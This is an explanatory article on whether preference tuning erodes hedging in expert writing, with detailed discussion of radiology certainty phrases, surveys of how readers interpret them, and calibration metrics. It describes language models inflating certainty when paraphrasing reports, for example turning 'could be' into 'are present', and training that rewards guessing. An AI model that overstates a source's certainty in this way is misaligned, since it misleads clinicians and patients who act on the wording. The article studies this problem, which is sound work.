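# Whether preference tuning erodes professional hedging in expert writing

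## What hedges do, and how preference tuning could change them

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "possibly" or "appears". Doctors, scientists and lawyers use hedges to show how far their evidence supports a claim, and people who depend on their reports act on that information. Language models now draft, simplify and summarize some of this writing. Most of these models have undergone preference tuning, which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of those raters, prefer. If raters favor confident prose, this training could make models drop hedges that experts chose on purpose.

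One chest X-ray report contained the sentence "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning that a little fluid may have collected around the lungs. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to paraphrase such sentences repeatedly, and in this one "could be" became "may be present" and then "are present".

A clinician who reads the radiologist's version still has to settle whether there is an effusion, and might examine the chest again, order an ultrasound, or wait if the patient is well. A clinician who reads the last paraphrase would naturally take the effusion as established and look for its cause. The difference may not matter much for tiny effusions, but it often does for pneumonia, where doubtful reports are common. In *Automated identification of pneumonia in chest radiograph reports in critically ill patients*, physicians reviewed nearly 2,500 reports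 and could not class 42% of them as either positive or negative, because they felt they needed clinical information from outside the report. Only 6.5% of the reports had wording that they judged conclusive for pneumonia or close to it. A rewrite that turned "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" would remove the clinician's reason to check whether the patient has it.

The opposite of a hedge is a booster, a word or phrase that raises commitment, such as "clearly" or "certainly". Readers tend to take a statement with neither as certain, so a model can make a claim sound certain without adding a booster. Professions also have set phrases, called certainty phrases, that signal how probable a finding is. In radiology, these range from "no evidence of" to "diagnostic of".

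Radiologists often use "hedging" as a criticism. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* defines it as unclear or evasive language that avoids a definite statement. Linguists use the word neutrally, and their sense is more useful here because "possible" looks the same whether the writer is being honest or evasive.

### Blurring the claim and limiting the commitment

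George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" into linguistics in 1972 for words that make things fuzzier or less fuzzy, such as "sort of" in "a penguin is sort of a bird." In *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) studied how physicians in a large pediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another. They found a high degree of uncertainty in the technical medicine as well as in the emotional and ethical questions, where one might expect it.

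Prince and colleagues also drew a distinction, still useful, between two kinds of hedges called approximators and shields. Approximators blur the content of a claim. A doctor who says "His feet were sort of blue" may be quite certain that he saw a color near blue. Shields leave the content alone and limit the speaker's commitment to it. A doctor who says "I think his feet were blue" names a definite color but is unsure that it's right. A speaker can also shield a claim by attributing it to somebody else, as in "according to her estimates".

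The distinction is easier to draw in invented examples than in real talk. The linguistic survey *Hedging* agrees with the linguist John Skelton that it holds only in the abstract. A doctor who says "sort of blue", for example, may well be protecting himself too. The survey goes further and holds that words become hedges only in context, so nobody can write a complete list of them.

Counting hedges by computer can miss qualifications that don't use the usual hedge words. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* gives the example of a CT report that reads "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level." A pulmonary embolism is a clot in the arteries of the lung. The last four words limit the claim to the larger arteries, so a clot further out remains possible, but none of those words would appear on an ordinary list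 of hedges. A summary that kept only "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" would therefore show no drop in the hedge count, even though it claimed much more than the radiologist did. Mistakes in either direction can harm the patient, since a missed clot delays life-saving treatment and a false alarm can lead to blood thinners and bleeding.

Hedging is also a norm in scientific writing. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, Hyland (2005) reports that hedges made up over 2% of all words in 26 cell and molecular biology articles, or one every few sentences. In a broader set of 56 articles from eight disciplines, he counted 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, or about 85 in a typical paper.

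The rate of hedging depends heavily on the field. Marketing articles had 20.0 hedges per 1,000 words and electrical engineering articles had 8.2. Hyland argues that writers in the softer fields hedge more because they can take less for granted about what their readers already accept. The pattern seems to have lasted. Smirnova (2026), in *Hedging in hard and soft disciplines*, found that hedging adverbs, verbs and noun phrases were more frequent in the soft sciences. A clustering algorithm also separated the hard and soft disciplines by their hedges, with the exceptions of mathematics and political science.

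Hedging also varies by genre. In three disciplines that Hyland compared, hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks. Textbooks present claims that a field has already accepted, so they have less to qualify. A model that rewrites a new finding in textbook style makes it sound accepted before the field has had years to check it.

Scientists hedge partly for precision, since "X may cause Y" is the accurate sentence when nobody has shown that X causes Y. But Hyland also describes hedges that protect an author's reputation in case the claim turns out to be wrong, and hedges such as "We suggest that", which show deference to readers who have yet to be convinced. He adds that the motive behind a given hedge is often unclear. Removing a hedge therefore does not always remove information. For example, cutting "we suggest" from a well-supported sentence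 may remove only a courtesy to the reader.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It learns hedging, like everything else, from its training data, which includes cautious journal articles and a great deal of less cautious journalism.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. The model tends to take on the style of those answers, whether brisk or careful.

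In the next stage, preference tuning, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which tends to give higher scores to answers raters would pick. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the raters' choices directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and also measures this change against the starting model.

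Preference tuning can turn raters' slight preference for unhedged answers into a large drop in the model's hedging. Suppose that raters comparing two otherwise identical answers pick the unhedged one 55 times in 100, and that the starting model hedges such answers 80% of the time. In the standard mathematics of both methods, full optimization multiplies the model's odds of leaving out the hedge by the raters' odds (55 to 45, or about 1.22) raised to the power of one over the penalty weight. At a weight of 0.1, a common choice for DPO, the power is ten and the factor is about 7.4, so hedging would fall from 80% to roughly 35%.

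These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real training runs stop short of the full optimum and real pairs of answers differ in many ways at once. The mechanism can also favor hedging. If raters picked the hedged answer 55 times in 100, the same calculation would bring hedging to about 97%, which is hardly better, because the model would then hedge nearly everything. The problem in either case is that raters usually see two pieces of text and never learn whether there was fluid around the lungs, so they can reward how a claim sounds much more easily than how well it fits the evidence.

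Many current models also train on problems with checkable answers. A program compares the model's result with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, so the reward depends on correctness and not on a rater's preferences. In the simplest version, "probably 12" and "12" earn the same reward, so the training doesn't directly encourage or discourage the hedge. It can still affect hedging indirectly, because if a wrong guess is penalized no more than "I don't know", guessing is the better policy, and a model may learn to commit to an answer when it should have held back. Developers can avoid this by scoring the model's stated confidence along with its answer.

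### What would count as a loss

Calibration and resolution describe how good a set of hedges is. Calibration is how closely the stated certainty of claims matches how often they are true. MIT News uses the example of a weather app, which is well calibrated if it rains on about 83 percent of the days for which it gives an 83 percent chance of rain. Resolution is how much the share of true claims differs from one certainty phrase to another. The CT reports in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* had some resolution, because appendicitis was more common at each higher level of reported certainty. A radiologist who called every scan "30 percent likely", in a hospital where 30 percent of the patients had the disease, would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, so the reports would not help doctors tell which patients had it.

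Faithful uncertainty is wording that matches the model's own confidence or, when the model rewrites someone else's text, the certainty of the source. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines it for a model's own answers and counts both unnecessary and missing hedges as failures. A faithful answer can still be wrong, because a model can be confident in a false claim and word it confidently.

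The two halves of that definition apply to different tasks. A model that answers a medical question gives its own judgment, so checking its hedges requires an estimate of its confidence. Yona and colleagues estimate this by asking the same question many times and measuring how often the answers contradict each other. A model that simplifies a radiologist's report should not add its own judgment. Its hedges should be checked against the original wording, and if the radiologist was overconfident, a faithful rewrite will be too. Results from one task may not carry over to the other, because a model could be poor at detecting its own errors and still copy "cannot exclude" correctly.

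Hedging can fail in two ways. One is certainty inflation, where the rewrite expresses more certainty than its source, as with the effusions. (The reverse, certainty deflation, also happens.) The other is the vague default, a generic hedge or disclaimer that a writer attaches however strong the evidence is. An example from radiology is "clinical correlation recommended". Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, notes that clinicians particularly disdain this phrase, and warns that referring doctors come to see consistently hedged reports as useless.

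Both losses can occur in one output. A model might turn "There could be tiny pleural effusions" into "There are tiny pleural effusions. Please consult your doctor." The two versions look about equally cautious, but the second drops the doubt about the finding and adds advice that would fit any report.

Asking whether preference tuning erodes professional hedging raises separate questions that need different evidence. To find out whether models change the hedges, researchers can compare outputs with their sources, claim by claim. To find out whether the changed hedges inform readers less, they need the true rates of disease, or at least tests of what readers conclude. If a model always turned "possible" into "probable" and "probable" into "almost certain", calibration would suffer, but the cases would still be in separate groups, and readers could in principle learn the new meanings. If it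 turned both phrases into plain statements, readers could not recover the difference. Some hedges carry little information to begin with. When reviewers in the appendicitis study reassessed the wording of the reports without looking at the scans again, the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%.

The hardest of the three questions is whether preference tuning is the cause, because several kinds of training separate a finished assistant from its base model. Supervised fine-tuning may have taught it a brisk style before any rater compared two answers, and training on checkable answers may have encouraged it to guess. The base model may already have learned from newspapers to report tentative findings as facts. Belem and colleagues list preference tuning as one possible cause of the inflation they measured, but their experiments do not separate it from the others. Doing so would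 require having the same model rewrite the same reports just before and just after preference tuning.

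## The certainty phrases of radiology and how clinicians and patients read them

A radiology report usually ends with an impression, a short summary of the radiologist's interpretation of the images. McCoubrie (2026) notes in *The rules of actionable reporting* that the impression is the only part busy clinicians are sure to read. A hedge there is therefore more likely to affect the patient's care than one earlier in the report, and researchers who count certainty phrases often search only the impression.

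### How often the phrases occur

In *Between Always and Never*, Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020) searched for about 50 uncertainty terms in the impressions of 642,569 reports written by 171 radiologists at one academic hospital between 2011 and 2015. At least one of the terms appeared in 33.8% of the reports. Among the most common were "likely", "could" and "versus", as in "infection versus inflammation".

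About 55% of chest reports and 54% of abdominal reports contained an uncertainty term, compared with 30% of general radiologists' reports. The rate for individual radiologists ranged from 20% to 55%. It varied widely even within a specialty, and years of experience did not explain the differences.

To check the word list, Callen and colleagues asked two other radiologists to read samples of the impressions and judge whether the writer was expressing uncertainty or hedging. The two agreed on 84% of the reports that both read. The list's results matched one reader's judgments 91% of the time and the other's 84% of the time, so it did about as well as a second radiologist. However, almost a third of the reports it flagged did not sound uncertain to the second reader.

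*Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* used a shorter list of 16 certainty phrases and found a similar total, with at least one phrase in 37% of 5,598 abdominal reports from three months of 2016. The list includes phrases that signal near certainty, such as "represents" and "diagnostic of", which Callen and colleagues did not count. At a large academic hospital in the same year, 43% of 370,881 reports of nearly all types had such a phrase, as did 68% of the CT reports.

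An earlier survey found good agreement about the meaning of only three of the 16 phrases: "diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely". Only 6% of the abdominal reports with any certainty phrase had one of these three, and no radiologist used them in more than 14% of such reports. Radiologists most often used "likely" and "may represent".

Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, examined 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which annotators had already marked each finding as definite or tentative. About 15% of the 14,049 findings were tentative. The researchers used a language model to extract the hedging phrases attached to these findings, and kept the 42 that occurred at least ten times. The most frequent was "or", with 373 uses, followed by "likely" (239), "may" (215), "suggesting" (74) and "cannot be excluded" (71). "Or" is a hedge because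 a radiologist who writes "atelectasis or pneumonia" (collapsed lung tissue or an infection) has not committed to either diagnosis.

Rabaey and colleagues wanted to give each tentative finding a probability. Earlier researchers had asked experts to put numbers on certainty phrases, but the answers varied too much to be reliable. Rabaey and colleagues instead gave four language models an easier task, judging which of two sentences sounded more certain that a finding was present. The models compared each of the 861 possible pairs of phrases ten times, with different example sentences each time and the name of the finding blanked out. The researchers then treated each comparison as a match and ranked the phrases with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players of competitive games. "Most likely" ranked highest and "less likely" lowest.

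Two radiologists then read ten example sentences for each of those two phrases and estimated the chance that the finding was present. Their estimates averaged 84% for "most likely" and 17% for "less likely". An S-shaped curve through these two points converts any score μ into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089(μ − 24.89)))

Each tentative sentence got a score based on the models' comparisons of it with sentences containing the ranked phrases, so the rest of its wording could affect the score. For example, "probably pneumonia given patient history" could get a different score from "probably pneumonia". A score of 24.89 converts to a probability of 50%, and higher scores convert to higher probabilities. The tentative findings averaged 46% and ranged from 10% to 89%.

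These numbers describe how certain the wording sounds, and they all depend on how two radiologists read two phrases. The ranking of the phrases has better support. Six doctors compared 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. One general practitioner agreed 82% of the time and another only 66%.

### Why radiologists hedge

Much of the hedging comes from the limits of the images. In the chest X-ray reports that Rabaey and colleagues used, 49% of mentions of pneumonia were tentative, compared with 1% of mentions of pneumothorax (air around the lung). Pneumonia is hard to identify on an X-ray because fluid and collapsed tissue can produce a similar white patch. These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast, since most mentions of pneumothorax are routine statements that there is none.

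Cuna, Rathore and colleagues (2024), in *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis*, compared the wording of 113 X-ray reports and 24 ultrasound reports on the disease, a dangerous inflammation of the bowel in premature babies. They scored the wording from 1 (least uncertain) to 4. For gas in the bowel wall, a sign of the disease, the median score was 3 on X-ray and 1 on ultrasound. Ten of the 22 radiologists read both kinds of image, and neither experience nor specialty made a detectable difference to the scores. The study had only 16 babies, but it suggests that the same radiologists write with more certainty when the image gives them clearer evidence.

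Radiologists also hedge because they often don't know enough about the patient. Cuna and colleagues cite a review of 250 X-ray and ultrasound examinations in which 47% of the request forms had incomplete clinical information or none. This matters because a white patch in the lung means something different in a patient with a fever than in one who has just had surgery. McCoubrie argues that when the clinician asks a clear question and supplies the history, the radiologist can hedge less or not at all.

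Radiologists may also hedge because they fear being sued. In *Communication in radiology* (2022), da Silva, Mendes and colleagues asked doctors at a cancer center in São Paulo how reports should describe a tumor's contact with a blood vessel. A brief statement that the tumor extends to the vessel suited 94% of the referring physicians but only 64% of the radiologists. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that radiologists are wary of a firm statement that could change the whole treatment, partly because it could lead to a lawsuit. But hedging seems to be a poor way to avoid legal trouble. McCoubrie cites evidence that it does not shield radiologists from liability, and Callen and colleagues point out that failing to communicate real uncertainty can also lead to lawsuits.

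Some hedging is just habit. A radiologist writing in The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) admits to several verbal tics from his training and says "cannot exclude" annoyed his supervisor most. Brady thinks almost all radiologists occasionally avoid committing themselves, and some do so much more often. Habit would also help explain why colleagues in the same specialty hedge at such different rates, though differences between their patients may also contribute.

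### The case against hedging, and the reply

Radiologists who campaign against hedging argue that it leads to unnecessary tests and leaves clinicians unsure what to do. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites a 75% likelihood of follow-up imaging when a report read "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded", compared with 2% when it read "benign cyst". The paper also cites a study of children's abdominal ultrasounds in an emergency department, where uncertain reports more often led to CT scans and were associated with longer stays.

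McCoubrie adds that clinicians fail to follow radiologists' recommendations in 20–50% of cases and are more likely to follow those worded in absolute terms. He thinks an unnecessarily vague report does a disservice to everyone involved, including the radiologist.

These are real drawbacks, but they do not show that the firmer wording was right. If some of the "most likely" cysts are tumors, some of the follow-up scans will find them. The scans are wasted only if the radiologist could already have ruled out a tumor but wrote "not excluded".

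The same gap affects attempts to train radiologists to hedge less. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence* describes two teaching sessions at Aga Khan University Hospital in Karachi. Before the first session, a sample of 40 reports contained 82 certainty phrases, or about two per report. After each session, a new sample of 50 reports averaged about one. The share of phrases expressing intermediate certainty, such as "possible", fell from 63% to 49%, and the share expressing high certainty rose from 28% to 46%.

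The investigators call this an improvement in diagnostic confidence, but they counted phrases without checking the diagnoses, and the samples contained different patients. The radiologists may have dropped empty hedges or learned to sound surer than they were. A developer who tunes a language model on raters' preference for confident prose would have the same problem interpreting a fall in hedges.

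Even the critics accept that reports must express uncertainty. McCoubrie writes that most studies, if not all, involve some uncertainty because radiologists reason from probabilities. He wants radiologists to use the conclusion to explain their doubt in ordinary sentences, much as they would to a colleague, and perhaps to invite the clinician to discuss the case. A radiologist might replace "cannot exclude pneumonia" with "This is probably collapsed lung, but early pneumonia could look the same." The new sentence is still hedged, but the clinician now knows which diagnosis the radiologist favors and what else it could be.

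*Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* replies on ethical grounds that patients need to know about uncertainty that bears on their choices, whether or not hearing about it makes them feel better. On this view, a patient's or clinician's preference for a confident report does not justify leaving out the doubt.

### Certainty scales

Another remedy is to keep the phrases but fix their meanings. Panicek and Hricak (2016), in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a scale that they developed in 2009 at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. It has five levels:

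| Phrase | Intended probability |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | Above 90% |
| Suspicious for / probable | About 75% |
| Possible | About 50% |
| Less likely | About 25% |
| Unlikely | Below 10% |

The center prints the scale in each report, so readers don't have to remember it. "Cannot exclude" is missing from it. A radiologist who follows the scale has to decide whether the disease is merely "less likely" or actually "unlikely", which is a decision that "cannot exclude" lets the writer avoid. (Whether half of the patients with a "possible" finding really have it is a separate question.)

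The scale did change how radiologists wrote. In prostate MRI reports from 2007, they had used 49 terms for how sure they were that a tumor had spread beyond the prostate. In 2011, 85% of such reports used a term from the scale. According to da Silva and colleagues, the center introduced the scale over five years and had to change the department's culture.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston asked its radiologists which phrases they preferred for six levels of certainty, and 142 of 239 replied. The most common choice for complete confidence was "consistent with", but only 45% picked it. About half chose "may represent" for the middle level. Overall agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

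A committee then drew up a scale with lists of terms to use and terms to avoid. Among twelve radiologists who volunteered to try it, recommended terms rose from 80% to 86% of the certainty terms they used. The gain was small partly because they had little room to improve. Abdominal radiologists could also insert the scale at the end of a report. They did so in 3.6% of eligible reports in the first month and in 40% after two years, with large differences between individuals. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's, has also taught the scale in a staff course (Shinagare 2021, *Diagnostic Certainty Scale*).

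Radiologists are less keen on such scales than the doctors who read their reports. In São Paulo, 86% of referring physicians thought a standard list was a great idea, compared with 68% of radiologists. Most of the other radiologists were willing to use one when they found it plausible, and only two of the 56 rejected it. Panicek and Hricak had found experienced radiologists more reluctant, but da Silva and colleagues found no difference by experience. But McCoubrie wrote in October 2026 that standard lists were still not widespread, despite this willingness.

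### How physicians read the phrases

Surveys suggest that physicians understand the phrases differently. In a much-cited 2003 study, Khorasani and colleagues found poor agreement when radiologists and referring doctors ranked common phrases by certainty. Da Silva and colleagues repeated the exercise with 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians, who placed ten terms on a scale from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favor). Agreement was again poor, with kappa values of 0.10 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

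Other surveys found more agreement. Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, asked 32 radiologists and 42 emergency physicians to match 18 phrases to five probabilities, from below 10% to above 90%. The two groups differed significantly on only one phrase, "compatible with", which sounded more certain to the radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?* describes a survey about metastatic cancer in which the two groups also agreed on most of the terms.

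*How certain are radiologists*, by Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues, suggests that part of the conflict comes from asking doctors to rank phrases. A dozen similar phrases are hard to put in order, and two doctors who both think that "suspicious" and "suggestive" mean about 75% may still rank them differently. When 54 radiologists at a Philadelphia teaching hospital instead sorted 26 terms into five levels, their answers were fairly consistent.

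The other part of the explanation is that two groups can agree on average while their members disagree. In São Paulo the group averages were close for most terms, but individual radiologists rated "compatible" anywhere from 1 to 10, though some extreme ratings may come from people who read the scale backwards. A patient's care depends on one radiologist and one or two clinicians, so the spread matters at least as much as the averages.

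The table gives average ratings for terms that appear in both surveys, with standard deviations in brackets. A larger standard deviation means individuals disagreed more. The surveys used scales of different lengths, so the numbers can be compared down a column but not directly between surveys.

| Term | Lakhani and colleagues: radiologists (1–5) | da Silva and colleagues: radiologists (1–10) | da Silva and colleagues: referring physicians (1–10) |
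|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 4.44 (0.67) | 9.21 (1.41) | 9.24 (0.99) |
| Consistent | 4.60 (0.66) | 9.00 (1.41) | 8.65 (1.52) |
| Suspicious | 3.84 (0.43) | 8.20 (0.84) | 7.44 (1.11) |
| Suggestive | 3.65 (0.57) | 7.80 (0.96) | 7.59 (1.13) |
| Probably | 3.70 (0.56) | 7.75 (1.08) | 8.03 (0.80) |
| Possibly | 2.77 (0.61) | 6.93 (1.35) | 7.79 (1.25) |
| Unlikely | 1.84 (0.37) | 2.66 (1.83) | 2.85 (1.52) |

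"Probably" works well in both surveys, but "possibly" is the most problematic term. The Philadelphia radiologists put it a little below 50%, close to the Memorial Sloan Kettering scale's value for "possible". The referring physicians in São Paulo rated it 7.79 out of 10, above "suspicious". A clinician who reads the words that way would reverse the order of "possible" and "suspicious" on the Memorial Sloan Kettering scale.

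The Philadelphia radiologists agreed most about phrases at the extremes of the scale. All of them gave "very unlikely" the lowest rating, and "diagnostic of" averaged 4.95 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.21. They disagreed most about "not excluded", which averaged 1.56, between the ratings for "below 10%" and "about 25%", with a standard deviation of 0.74.

A phrase can also be imprecise even when people largely agree on what it means. Probability estimates for "may represent" had a fairly small standard deviation in Philadelphia, but radiologists can use the phrase for a wide range of cases. The researchers in the MIT News article treat it as a broad spread of probabilities centered on 50%.

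Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, asked 33 radiologists and 67 other doctors and medical students how confident a radiologist was when using various expressions. Most members of the two groups chose the same range for 26 of 36 questions. The exceptions included "probable" and "suggestive of", but also "normal" and "none detected", which few people would think of as hedges. It seems that even a plain statement can leave readers unsure how much the radiologist has ruled out.

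Well before these surveys, Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, pooled 20 studies of 52 probability expressions, many of them with physicians and other medical workers. The average meaning of most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. The main exception was "possible", which meant different things to different people. They also found that adding "very" moves a word about halfway toward the nearest end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%. A model that cuts "very" from "very likely" as padding would roughly double the stated chance that the claim is false, from about 15% to 30%.

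### How patients read them

Patients can increasingly read their own reports online, and their interpretations differ from radiologists' much more than other doctors' do. Researchers at a hospital in St. Louis asked 115 patients waiting for scans and 59 radiologists how likely cancer was when a report used each of ten phrases. Both groups answered on a scale of 1 (0–25%), 2 (26–50%), 3 (51–75%), 4 (76–99%) and 5 (100%). They differed significantly on eight of the phrases (Ridley, 2016, *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear*). The table shows the 95% confidence intervals, which appear to be for the average scores.

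| Phrase, followed by "metastatic disease" | Patients | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic for | 3.1–3.6 | 4.7–4.9 |
| Represent | 3.3–3.7 | 4.7–4.9 |
| Consistent with | 2.4–2.9 | 3.9–4.2 |
| Probably | 4.0–4.4 | 3.5–3.8 |
| May represent | 2.4–2.8 | 2.3–2.6 |
| Cannot be excluded | 2.0–2.5 | 1.6–1.9 |

Patients took "probably" to be more certain than "diagnostic for", which reverses the radiologists' order. They also rated "consistent with" about as certain as "may represent". That fits everyday English, where evidence is consistent with any theory it doesn't contradict, but radiologists use the phrase for a diagnosis they are nearly sure of. The opposite happened with "cannot be excluded", which sounded more alarming to patients than to radiologists. Two thirds of the patients had finished college, so a broader group might have had more trouble.

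Because of these differences, a rewrite that keeps a hedge word for word may not keep its meaning. If a model copies "consistent with metastatic disease" into a summary for the patient, the patient may think the odds are little better than even. "Very probably metastatic disease" might bring the patient closer to what the radiologist meant, but a program that compares the two texts would flag it as inflated certainty. A test of whether a hedge survives rewriting should therefore specify who will read the result.

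Simpler language alone does not solve the problem. *The impact of different radiology report formats on patient information processing*, a review, found that patients had difficulty judging the size of a risk from a report. Lay summaries generally made reports easier to understand, but patients with prostate cancer in one study said the summaries made their overall cancer risk seem higher. The review does not establish whether these patients had underestimated the risk before or overestimated it afterward.

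### Scales in other professions

Intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, when a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies now have a written scale on which "likely" means 55–80%, while on the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) it means at least 66%. Readers don't automatically follow either scale. Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave IPCC sentences to people in 24 countries, who took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the intelligence scale with 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched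 the scale 32% of the time without any guide, and 66% of the time with the range in brackets after the phrase. A table that readers could click to open brought no substantial improvement. A radiologist might therefore do better to write "possible (about 50%)" than to rely on a key elsewhere in the report, especially if a language model will summarize the report and may leave the key out.

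## Whether radiologists' phrases match how often disease is present

If "likely pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" turned out to be pneumonia equally often, a model that swapped one phrase for the other would remove no information. Surveys can't show whether they do, because they record only what people think the phrases mean. In *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, three radiologists agreed closely on how certain each report sounded (average kappa 0.84), but nobody checked which patients had a clot.

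A mismatch can affect treatment because doctors act on these phrases. According to MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*, a doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" may order a CT scan to confirm it, while one who reads "likely pneumonia" may start antibiotics immediately.

### Checking X-ray reports against CT scans

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital, dated January to September 2023. Each patient had both scans within 12 hours, so their lungs should have changed little between them. CT shows more detail, so the researchers treated the X-ray report as a prediction and the CT report as the correct answer.

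The researchers used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to extract each condition and the phrase describing how likely it was. For example, it should extract "likely" for pneumonia and "possibly" for edema (fluid in the lungs) from "likely pneumonia and possibly edema". On about 150 hand-labeled samples, it was right 97% of the time for X-ray reports and 91% for CT reports. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same samples to refine the method.

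When a CT report says that a condition "may" be present, Wang and colleagues count the patient as a fraction of a case. The fraction is the chance that the phrase means a probability of at least 50%, so a phrase whose possible meanings are spread evenly around 50% counts as half a case.

### Phrases as distributions

Earlier researchers usually gave each phrase a single probability, such as 90% for "high confidence". Wang and colleagues give each phrase a distribution over the probabilities it could stand for. This lets them distinguish "maybe" from "exactly equal probability", since both average 50% but "maybe" covers a much wider range.

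The curves come from the hospital's survey of 142 radiologists about their preferred phrases for different levels of certainty. "Possibly" was the choice of 4.9% of them for the 0–5% level, 17.6% for 10–25%, 16.9% for 25–75% and 0.7% for 75–90%. (The rest preferred other phrases at those levels.)

For each phrase, Wang and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to the answers. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), and for a given mean, a larger α + β makes it narrower. They chose the curve with the same mean and variance as the answers. If each answer for "possibly" is treated as the midpoint of its range, the mean is about 30% and the standard deviation about 19 percentage points, which gives roughly Beta(1.4, 3.2).

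Researchers can also build such curves without a survey. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits Beta distributions to scores that language models gave to sentences containing each hedge. This costs less than a survey, but the curves then reflect the models' scores, and doctors may interpret the hedges differently.

### Measuring the error

Let S be the stated probability of disease, and let Y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual disease rate among patients given that probability:

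ECE = E[ |E[Y | S] − S| ]

To estimate it, researchers divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins and calculate

ECE ≈ Σ p_m × |r_m − g_m|

where p_m is the share of reports in bin m, r_m is the share of those reports in which the disease was present, and g_m is their average stated probability.

A phrase's distribution can span several bins, so Wang and colleagues split each report across them in proportion to how much of the distribution lies in each. They use 100 bins, but two are enough to show the calculation.

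Suppose that 40 reports say "maybe edema" and 60 say "likely edema", and that CT finds edema in 20 of the first group (50%) and 36 of the second (60%). On a conference poster, Wang and colleagues give Beta(2, 2) as an example distribution for "maybe" and Beta(4, 1) for "likely". The distributions' means are 50% and 80%, so "likely" overstates how often edema is present in this example by 20 percentage points. Half of the "maybe" distribution lies below 50%, compared with 6.25% of the "likely" distribution.

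| | Below 50% | 50% and above |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from the 40 "maybe" reports | 20 | 20 |
| Weight from the 60 "likely" reports | 3.75 | 56.25 |
| Share with edema (r) | 51.6% | 57.4% |
| Average stated probability (g) | 32.6% | 79.0% |
| Gap | 18.9 points | 21.6 points |

The lower bin has 23.75% of the total weight and the upper bin 76.25%, so the ECE is 0.2375 × 0.189 + 0.7625 × 0.216, or about 0.21. If each phrase instead stood for a single number, 50% or 80%, the ECE would be 0.12, all of it from "likely".

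The extra error comes from the width of the curves, and it can make well-calibrated phrases look miscalibrated. Suppose 48 of the 60 "likely" patients had edema, so that edema was present exactly as often as the average of each phrase's curve implies. The ECE would still be about 0.105. The lower bin would have a disease rate of 55% against a stated 33%, which looks like underconfidence, and the upper bin would have 72% against a stated 79%, which looks like overconfidence.

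This happens because the reports contain only the word, not the probability the radiologist meant. A radiologist who means 30% by "maybe" may well see fewer cases of edema than one who means 70%, but the calculation has to assume the same disease rate for both.

### What the comparison found

Wang and colleagues found that disease was present more often than the radiologists implied when they used low-certainty terms like "possibly", and less often than they implied when they used high-certainty terms like "likely".

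The width of the curves would produce some of this pattern even if the radiologists were well calibrated, so the general result is weaker evidence than it appears. The result also depends on which survey is used to interpret the phrases. The hospital's radiologists say they mean roughly 30% by "possibly", which understates the risk. The referring physicians in São Paulo rated "possibly" above "suspicious", so they might have overestimated the risk from the same reports.

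The differences between conditions are harder to explain this way, because each phrase has the same curve for every condition, although radiologists may use a different mix of phrases for each. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), which is common, and overconfident about more ambiguous conditions such as infection, so a single correction for "likely" would not work equally well for every disease.

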